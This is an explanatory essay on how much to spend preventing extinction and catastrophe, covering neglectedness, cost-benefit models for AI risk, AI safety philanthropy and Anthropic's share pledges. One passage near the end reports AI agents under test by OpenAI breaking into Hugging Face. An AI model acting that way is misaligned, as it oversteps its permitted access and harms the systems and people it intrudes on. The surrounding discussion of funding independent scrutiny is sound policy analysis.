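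The boundary also affects importance. Wiblin's example is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to very poor people. When it was developing and testing the idea, the relevant scale was the one to two billion people who might eventually benefit. By 2016 most people in the field knew the case for cash, so a further donation mainly helped the people who received it, and it was better to ask how poor they were.

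### When new money helps old money

Feng argues that progress in most fields follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow while people learn and build infrastructure, then speeds up, then slows again as the field matures. In the middle phase, each new dollar can make earlier investments more valuable. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Feng cites. Yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. More solar panels lower the cost of later ones and encourage companies to build storage and charging stations. A donor who avoided solar because it was crowded would miss these effects.

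To test part of this argument, suppose the cost of a technology falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. A donor who pays for an extra $1 million of output now makes every later purchase slightly cheaper. If total output then grows by a tenth, later buyers save about $30,000 in total, and if it grows tenfold, they save about $520,000. Both figures are the same whether output so far is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion, because the saving depends only on how much output grows relative to its current level. Feng is therefore right that donors need not avoid a large market, but its size doesn't make their spending more useful. This kind of spending makes most sense for a small technology that is likely to become a large one. Feng's other example, meat substitutes, may be one, though advocates have already helped to secure over $2 billion of public funding for them.

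80,000 Hours once listed the US government's climate spending, roughly $8 billion a year, as one argument against working on climate change. *Against neglectedness* replied that an entrepreneur would hardly treat a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay out. But the cash would help a new firm if it went to the firm's suppliers and customers, and hurt it if it went to a rival with the same product.

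In a comment on the essay, 80,000 Hours suggested a way to model this for people and money, which often need each other:

effective resources = √(funding × talent)

If funding quadruples and the number of staff stays the same, one more person adds twice as much to effective resources. But if progress grows with the logarithm of effective resources, diminishing returns exactly cancel this gain. Under these assumptions, the value of one more person depends only on how many people already work on the problem, so someone choosing a career can ignore a field's budget.

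*Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) extends the objection to politics. It attributes the abolition of slavery to mass mobilisation and broad alliances, such as that between Quakers and evangelical Christians, and argues that neglectedness had nothing to do with it. The history shows how much the abolitionists achieved together, but not how much one more supporter added. A campaign that needs a majority is like the vaccine with an unknown cost, and an extra supporter matters most when the result is likely to be close.

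### First scan or direct estimate

Most critics would still use neglectedness to decide where to look first. *Against neglectedness* accepts that use. It objects mainly to giving neglectedness the same weight as the other two factors, or to dismissing a cause such as climate change just because it is not neglected. It would give more weight to personal fit, since a few unusually well-suited people often do much of the work that solves a problem. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. It has also said that complications like Oesterheld's probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order.

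Others would assess marginal value directly wherever they can. John Halstead treats neglectedness as only one of the factors that determine a problem's tractability. The thesis chapter, which its author posted in response to Halstead's essay, keeps all three factors but expresses doubt that anyone can score a whole problem without particular solutions in mind. It recommends using single factors to rule out problems whose solutions all look poor, such as saving a rare beetle (small stakes) or American gun control (strong opposition). Donors would then compare the best solutions to the remaining problems, first by rough judgement and then with explicit estimates.

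How much weight a donor should give neglectedness depends on what other evidence is available. A trial can show how many deaths bed nets prevent, and the total budget for malaria then adds little to the estimate. Nobody can run a trial of preventing extinction, so for most existential risks the budget is one of the few relevant figures a donor can look up.

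## How much would it be worth spending to prevent extinction?

To judge whether a budget is too small, we need some idea of what the work is worth. Economists have a standard way to price protection from death, and a few have applied it to extinction. Their estimates range from nothing to more than a fifth of national income, largely because nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. Counting future people as well can raise the estimates almost without limit.

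### Counting only people alive now

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys and from behaviour, such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies use figures of around $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

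The Stanford economist Charles Jones used the same figure for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid the risk. That is more than a year's American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

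Economists often estimate these values from risks of around 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than 1%, and the rule fails when the risk is large enough. For a 10% risk, it gives $1 million a person, which most people could never pay. A model can avoid this by assuming that each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 70% or more of consumption every year.

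Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable for a risk at least as large. However, the pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed the paper, doubts that Covid spending shows what a country would pay for safety from AI, which is a public good. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first.

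### How much safety the money buys

The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it. Jones models the risk that remains after spending x as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−kx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and k is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The last two figures are round numbers with no data behind them, and the paper then varies them.

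With these values, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year.

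The baseline figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, is too high for the assumptions behind it. That spending would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of the removable risk. By the paper's estimate, removing all of that risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to weigh ten years of risk reduction against a single year of lost consumption. If we count the cost in all ten years, the best amount to spend at the baseline values is nothing. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

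This isn't a good reason to spend nothing, because the baseline assumption about effectiveness is a pessimistic guess. It implies that $31 trillion would remove only a quarter of the total risk. The table below keeps the shape of the curve but varies the cost of halving the removable risk. The removable risk is 0.5%, or 1.7 million expected American deaths, so removing it all is worth $17 trillion.

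| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best spending per year for ten years |
|---|---|
| $31 trillion (baseline) | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $240 billion |
| $1 trillion | $360 billion |
| $100 billion | $69 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion |

Spending is worthwhile only if halving the removable risk costs less than about $12 trillion. As that cost falls, the best budget rises at first, then shrinks once a smaller sum is enough to remove most of the risk. The case for spending at least 1% of GDP therefore holds only if the cost is in a middle range, and nobody knows whether it is.

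In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If they slow it down, the delay in its benefits must be counted along with the spending.

### A test that governments already use

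In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate the cost of a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

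Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Governments also discount later benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and the discount rate is 7% a year, the value falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that value goes to Americans who are already alive.

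The estimate of 0.1 points is a judgement, and the package would break even at about 0.06. The estimate assumes about 30 times as much risk reduction per dollar as the baseline in Jones. This could be reasonable, since the package covers three kinds of catastrophe and starts with cheap measures that nobody has yet taken, but the gap shows that much of the disagreement is about how effective the spending would be.

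Part of the argument rests on the kind of disaster that has happened before. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) count both deaths and economic losses and reach an even higher figure, estimating that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

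All these calculations treat extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. Chevalier tested this against what the United States spends on asteroid defense. If about $3 billion halved the risk of a deadly strike over ten years, the country paid roughly $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of individual deaths, or they may misjudge very small risks. The low figure is consistent with either explanation, and it is evidence about what governments do rather than what they should do.

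### Several catastrophes at once

When the sums are large, passing a cost-benefit test does not always justify a project. Suppose two disasters will each halve future consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2015) calculate in *Averting Catastrophes* that it is worth giving up as much as 40% of present and future consumption to prevent one while the other remains a threat. Preventing both is worth 60%, not 80%, because people who have already given up 40% find further sacrifice much more painful. If preventing each disaster costs 35%, preventing either one passes the test on its own, but society does best by preventing only one.

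They then applied the method to seven dangers, using rough figures for each one's likelihood, damage and cost of prevention. The benefit of preventing each was greater than the cost. Yet with moderate aversion to risk, the best policy was to prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the best policy was to prevent four (a climate catastrophe, a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and floods) and accept the other three.

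Most of this concerns disasters that leave people alive but poorer, and extinction risks can interact the other way. If humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of destroying it, removing one raises the chance of survival by 25 points, from 25% to 50%. Removing the second raises it by another 50 points, to 100%. Removing one danger is therefore worth more when the others are small. Neither effect matters much for a package that costs a fraction of 1% of GDP, but both would matter if governments spent on the scale that Jones suggests.

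### If future people count

Parfit's thought experiment about nuclear war suggests that most of the loss in extinction is the loss of the future. Bostrom estimated the size of that loss in 2012. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made the best-known recent case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority. In Shulman and Thornley's summary, the argument is that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal.

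The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 million people will be born every year for a million years. The table shows how many future lives it is worth to cut the risk of extinction today by 0.1 percentage points.

| Yearly discount rate | Future lives saved, on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 million |
| 1% | 10 million |
| 3% | 3.3 million |
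| 7% | 1.4 million |

The same cut saves 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The future matters 12,500 times as much as the present with no discounting, but less than half as much as the present at a 3% discount rate.

Governments discount the future partly because money invested today would grow, and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. These are reasonable grounds for discounting money but much weaker grounds for discounting lives, since at 3% a year one death today would count for more than 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Parfit and many other philosophers therefore reject discounting for time alone. Economists disagree. Martin and Pindyck note that studies of markets suggest a rate of 2% to 5%, while some economists think it should be zero on ethical grounds.

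Others object that people who never exist lose nothing. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the missing billions do not count. These views have trouble with policies that change who is born. If we use up the world's resources, people in 200 years will be poor, but they will not be the same people who would have lived if we had been careful, so we will have made nobody worse off. The opposite view, that more good lives always make the world better, also has trouble, because it implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can disregard every figure in the table and still accept the case based on people alive now.

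### Why the future may be worth less

Even with no preference for the present, we have to discount future benefits for the chance that humanity will not be there to receive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a social discount rate equal to the individual death rate plus the yearly risk of extinction, minus the birth rate. A higher risk of extinction therefore lowers the value of the future, which weakens the incentive to protect it.

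The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar reasoning against Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v and the risk of extinction in every century is r. Someone who survives this century can expect a future, including this century, worth v/r. Removing all of this century's risk gains a chance r of reaching that future, so it is worth

r × v/r = v

That is a large gain, but it is only one century's worth of value, whether r is 1% or 50%. Work done today mostly lowers today's risk and leaves later dangers in place. The value becomes astronomical only if the risk is high now and will soon be very low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries of value. Thorstad thinks people who believe in such a "time of perils" have given too little reason to expect it to end.

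Economic growth may increase how much is worth spending. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society where new technology raises both consumption and danger, and where people can give up some consumption to be safer. A poor society accepts the danger because it needs the consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose and miss each dollar less, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if the value of an extra dollar drops quickly enough. Faster growth can then make survival more likely, because it shortens the dangerous period. In the paper's simulation, jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

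The result depends on good policy. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in an earlier version, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version ties risk to technology, and its authors think it survives the criticism. Shulman's objection, quoted in a 2020 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is harder to answer. The original model treated safety policy as if the whole world chose it together, but countries and companies compete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and that faster growth may not help if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. They also do not oppose regulating risky technologies. In a December 2025 revision, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically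 above zero and may be high.

Their model gives little support for spending more now. The simulation sets today's yearly risk at 0.1%, about the same as Jones assumes, yet the best policy is to give up nothing for safety for about 25 more years. They chose some of the figures to make the curve easy to see, and acknowledge that the long wait is an unappealing result of their simple equation.

### Made-up probabilities

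Everyone in this debate uses estimates that rest heavily on judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that wording can sway the answers, and quotes a former president of the main American AI society who complained that many of the survey questions took a doomer's perspective.

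This is a strong objection to multiplying a tiny probability by 10¹⁶ lives, since an error too small to notice could change the answer a millionfold. It is a weaker objection to the case for spending based on people alive now, which needs only a risk of around 1% a decade and would still hold if that figure were wrong by a modest factor. The estimates of what spending achieves are less reliable than the estimates of risk, which experts have at least debated at length.

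Caution could justify spending either more or less on preventing extinction. Lashkari suggests considering planners who distrust any single probability and choose whatever does best in the worst plausible case. They should spend more if the worst case is a very high risk of extinction, but keep the money if the worst case is that spending it achieves nothing.

### What a democracy can be asked to pay

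If losing the future would be an overwhelming loss, almost no sacrifice today is too great to prevent it. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that believed this might pay scientists to abandon even slightly risky research, build underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Because voters would throw out such a government, Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

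They think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures against engineered pandemics and dangerous AI would pass the ordinary test anyway, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halved the chance of an outbreak, the total risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points. But if early detection had already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, safer laboratories would reduce the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

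The numbers are invented, so they illustrate diminishing returns but don't show how quickly returns diminish. By Bostrom's reckoning, even a small remaining difference would be worth more than everything else a government does. The argument is therefore more convincing as advice about what voters will accept than as a claim that longtermists would lose little.

Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild, do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund these projects according to how much citizens are willing to pay to help future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

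## How much is spent now, and by whom?

Philanthropists will give about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026 if they meet their targets, more than three times as much as in 2025. The total covers the thirteen funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, last updated on 1 November. Many of the figures are estimates, and some include money for work outside AI.

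### AI safety

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | An allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate for AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from job adverts since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
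| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | One completed grant round, mostly for AI |
| Eight others | $32 million | $238 million | Mostly plans and estimates |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The totals count some money twice, because several of these funders give to each other. The 2026 column is much less certain than the 2025 one. By autumn, Coefficient's public database listed only $287 million of catastrophic-risk grants for the year, though it left out at least two large ones, of $160 million and more than $70 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November.

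Most of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They supply most of the budget of Coefficient, which accounts for 72% of the total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also growing because of Moskovitz, who is adding $29 million this year. Its original donor, Jaan Tallinn, is giving $34 million, about what the whole fund gave last year.

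The table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, and the American equivalent began with about $10 million. The British institute also runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, to which companies and foundations contribute. The companies' safety teams may cost as much as some of the larger funders give.

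In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations focused on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The count leaves out many academics and Chinese groups, but includes some people at broad institutes who mostly work on other things. It is probably too low overall, and it is already out of date, since training fellowships alone expected at least 2,000 people to finish in 2026.

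Academic research has grown even faster. Bostrom charted paper counts made in 2012 and showed that scholars had written far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. That comparison is now out of date, at least for AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at the research venues it examined in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. With a looser keyword search, *Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 in 2025, about 12% of the total. But much of this work has little to do with extinction. For example, a paper on how to stop a chatbot from revealing private data may count as safety research.

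Companies spend far more than this on AI itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is roughly 700 times what the thirteen funders gave that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for another $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). It has 5,300 employees, almost five times as many as the 2025 count found in all of AI safety.

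### Pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids

Spending on the other dangers is harder to add up, because governments do most of it and usually have other aims as well.

The United States spends billions of dollars a year on preparing for disease outbreaks and biological attacks. Most of that would be useful against an engineered pandemic, but little of it is designed for one that could threaten civilisation. The treaty that bans biological weapons has a tiny staff. In *The Precipice*, Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million in 2020, less than an average McDonald's restaurant's. Member states agreed in 2022 to add one post to the treaty's support unit, but the treaty still has no inspectors. Some of the new AI money will help, since Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation also fund protection against biological threats.

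Philanthropic spending on nuclear security fell from roughly $50 million a year to roughly $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest donor, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Governments spend far more. The American budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials is over $2 billion a year, but it mainly pays for securing and monitoring dangerous material. A government agency is also badly placed to criticise its own country's nuclear strategy. That criticism comes from think tanks and campaigners, who depend heavily on philanthropic money.

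NASA is the only large funder of asteroid defence. Its planetary defence programme has recently received about $150 million to $300 million a year, and much of the increase has gone to a space telescope that will search for dangerous objects. Philanthropic funding for AI safety was already well above that level in 2025.

Ord also wrote in 2020 that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it. This is probably still true if we count only work aimed at existential risk. The world spends about $60 billion a year on ice cream, and the thirteen AI safety funders expect to give about 3% of that. But a few years ago, AI safety funding was only a small fraction of 1% of ice cream spending.

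### Where the $370 billion comes from

Much larger sums may be on the way. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that people and institutions linked to OpenAI and Anthropic hold about $370 billion that they intend to give away. The estimate adds three pools, using the companies' valuations in May 2026:

- **The OpenAI Foundation** owns 26% of a company valued at $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
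- **Anthropic's seven founders** have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, the pledge is worth about $90 billion.
- **Anthropic's employees** have promised shares that the company will match with more of its own. An earlier estimate put this pool at $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion, and Ransohoff raised it to $60 billion.

Ransohoff then assumed that donors would pay out 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors paid out 15%, they would give around $100 billion a year. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

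The payout rate is the weakest part of this estimate. In a conversation published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that the wealthy have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year, even during earlier booms. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield less than $6 billion. The rates aren't quite comparable, because Ransohoff's 10% applies only to money that people have already set aside for giving. But much of that money may sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction at once and set no deadline for passing the money to charities. One reason to expect faster giving, Reich said, is that people who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their donations for later. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, thought 10% "not a crazy assumption" but said the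 range of possible outcomes was very wide.

### How much would reach AI safety

Most of the $37 billion would go to causes other than AI safety. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much would reach AI safety in a strict sense. The model starts with $311 billion of assets, then adjusts for when donors can sell their shares, how much they pay out each year and which causes they choose. In its central scenario, AI safety receives $6.84 billion a year from 2028, about 2% of the assets. More of this would come from the founders than from the OpenAI Foundation, although the Foundation's pool is almost three times as large. The Foundation has large programmes in medicine and support for civil society, so a lower share for AI safety is plausible.

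In the model, the field can use only $920 million of this well in 2028, and cannot use all of it until 2033. These capacity figures look too low. The model's figure for total funding in 2025 is $220 million, but Coefficient says it alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training that year. The funders in Manifund's list expect their 2026 giving to be twice the model's capacity figure for 2028. Some of the gap comes from the model's narrower definition of AI safety. A shortage of people to assess grants and run projects could still hold back spending, but nobody has a good estimate of the limit.

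### What the Anthropic share offering changed

Anthropic was not yet publicly traded when Ransohoff wrote. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) had announced a fourth pool, a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half.

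*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share. The founders' pledge was worth another $112 billion at the offering price of $83. That $112 billion is less than Ransohoff's method would give for a company of this size, and it implies that the founders own about 9% of Anthropic rather than 13%. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its May valuation brings the total at the offering price to about $470 billion.

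Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the new fund has no timetable for giving anything away. It is also unclear whether AI safety will be a priority. Anthropic's example of what the fund might do is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

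Charities are preparing anyway, but cautiously. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes the head of an animal welfare group who said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Some people had already left their jobs for projects that then lost their funding.

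### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* takes this arrangement as a sign of how the field will work. Coefficient's money comes mostly from Facebook shares, but the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine. TNW argues that if those shares crash, funding for scrutiny will shrink as the need for it grows.

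A crash in AI share prices would clearly reduce the money available. Between Thursday 19 November and the following Monday, Anthropic's shares fell from about $95 to $87.64. This took $12 billion off the value of its charitable commitments, more than six times what all thirteen AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Whether a crash would also increase the need for scrutiny depends on its cause. If investors sold because AI had turned out to be less capable than they hoped, there would be less to worry about. The need could grow if they sold after a serious accident, or because a price war had pushed companies to cut spending, including on safety.

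Even if the share price were steady, the conflict of interest would remain. A researcher whose salary depends on Anthropic's value has a reason to avoid findings that would lower it, and a donor who still holds shares has a reason not to fund a campaign for strict regulation. Some funders have tried to avoid such conflicts. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it donates the shares to a malaria charity by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

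Anthropic's new fund and the OpenAI Foundation have much weaker protection. Anthropic owns its fund outright. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a separate nonprofit, but one critic in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* worries that it is tightly bound to the company. By contrast, when California health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate governance.

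### Which problems are still neglected

AI safety is no longer neglected in absolute terms. If returns are logarithmic, funding grew enough from 2025 to 2026 that an extra dollar now does less than a third as much good as it did a year ago, lowering the field's score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about one point. The field is still neglected relative to the stakes if the risk is anywhere near what many researchers think. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against several catastrophes would cost up to $40 billion a year in the United States alone and still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

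Independent work on nuclear policy is neglected in both senses. It receives about a sixtieth of what AI safety funders expect to give, and it has shrunk while AI safety has grown. The international system for enforcing the ban on biological weapons is also neglected in both senses. Pandemic preparedness as a whole receives plenty of money by comparison, but defence against the worst engineered diseases is neglected.

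Asteroid defence is the least neglected of the four relative to the size of the risk. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. These are rough personal judgements, and the first is much higher than many experts would accept. But even if the risk from AI were a thousand times lower than Ord's figure, it would still be a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets. AI safety philanthropy in 2026, however, will be at most about twelve times NASA's planetary defence budget.

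## Why do governments pay too little for prevention?

A government can solve the free-rider problem within a country by taxing everyone who benefits from a public good. The problem remains between countries because nobody can tax a state. But free riding doesn't explain why governments neglect dangers to their own citizens. To explain that, we need to look at what voters notice and reward.

### Free riding among countries

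Suppose the world consists of 100 equal countries, and each can spend $1 billion a year to make a catastrophe less likely. Each contribution is worth $50 billion to the world, but the countries share that benefit equally, so the one that pays gets back only $500 million. If all 100 contribute, each pays $1 billion and receives $50 billion in benefits. Yet each would be $500 million better off if it stopped paying, whatever the others did.

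With only 25 countries, a contributor would get back $2 billion for its $1 billion and would gladly pay alone. With 50 it would break even, and with more than 50 it would lose. In general, suppose each dollar that a country spends brings b dollars of benefit to each of N countries. Everyone gains if all contribute, but nobody gains by contributing alone, when

bN > 1 > b

The economist Scott Barrett uses this condition in a model of climate negotiations, which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise. In the example, b is 0.5 and bN is 50.

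The countries could sign a treaty, but each would still be tempted to leave it. The other 99 could threaten to stop contributing if one did. Carrying this out would cost each of them $48.5 billion a year, so nobody would believe the threat. Barrett argues in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a punishment works only if it is severe and credible, and that severe punishments become less credible as more countries take part.

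Countries are unequal, and a large one may act alone. If one country receives a quarter of the benefit, the first $1 billion it spends brings it $12.5 billion, so it pays and the others benefit without paying. But it will still spend too little. If it starts with the most effective measures, it will stop when another $1 billion would bring the world less than $4 billion, because its own share would be less than $1 billion. The world would gain from further spending until the benefit of another $1 billion fell to $1 billion.

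Cutting emissions of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is a real example. American officials estimated in 1988 that halving these emissions would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost, even if no other country did the same.

Free riding among countries explains less of America's low spending on prevention than it might seem to. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against catastrophes passed a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives. If they are right about what the package would achieve, the United States should buy it even if no other country contributes.

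Governments have underfunded such bargains before. Ending smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, more than the entire ten-year campaign needed in international aid, yet voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive. Barrett thinks this was mainly because donors did not realise how much they would gain.

### Whose effort counts

In the example, every contribution adds to the same total. Barrett calls this a summation good. With a best-shot good only the largest effort counts, and with a weakest-link good only the smallest does. The table shows how much protection everyone gets if three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 1.

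| | Best shot | Summation | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 10, 4 and 1 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| The first country adds 1 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| The last country adds 1 | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett imagines that we learn of a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that its deflection would be funded, because even one country would gain by paying for all of it. Funding for the search for undiscovered asteroids is less certain, because the expected benefit is much smaller and several countries could each afford to pay but prefer to wait for another to do it.

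Disease surveillance is closer to a weakest-link good, because the country where an outbreak begins has the best chance of catching it early. When the lung disease SARS appeared in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. They had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. If a country fails to report an outbreak, others can still detect it by testing travellers and wastewater, but they find out later.

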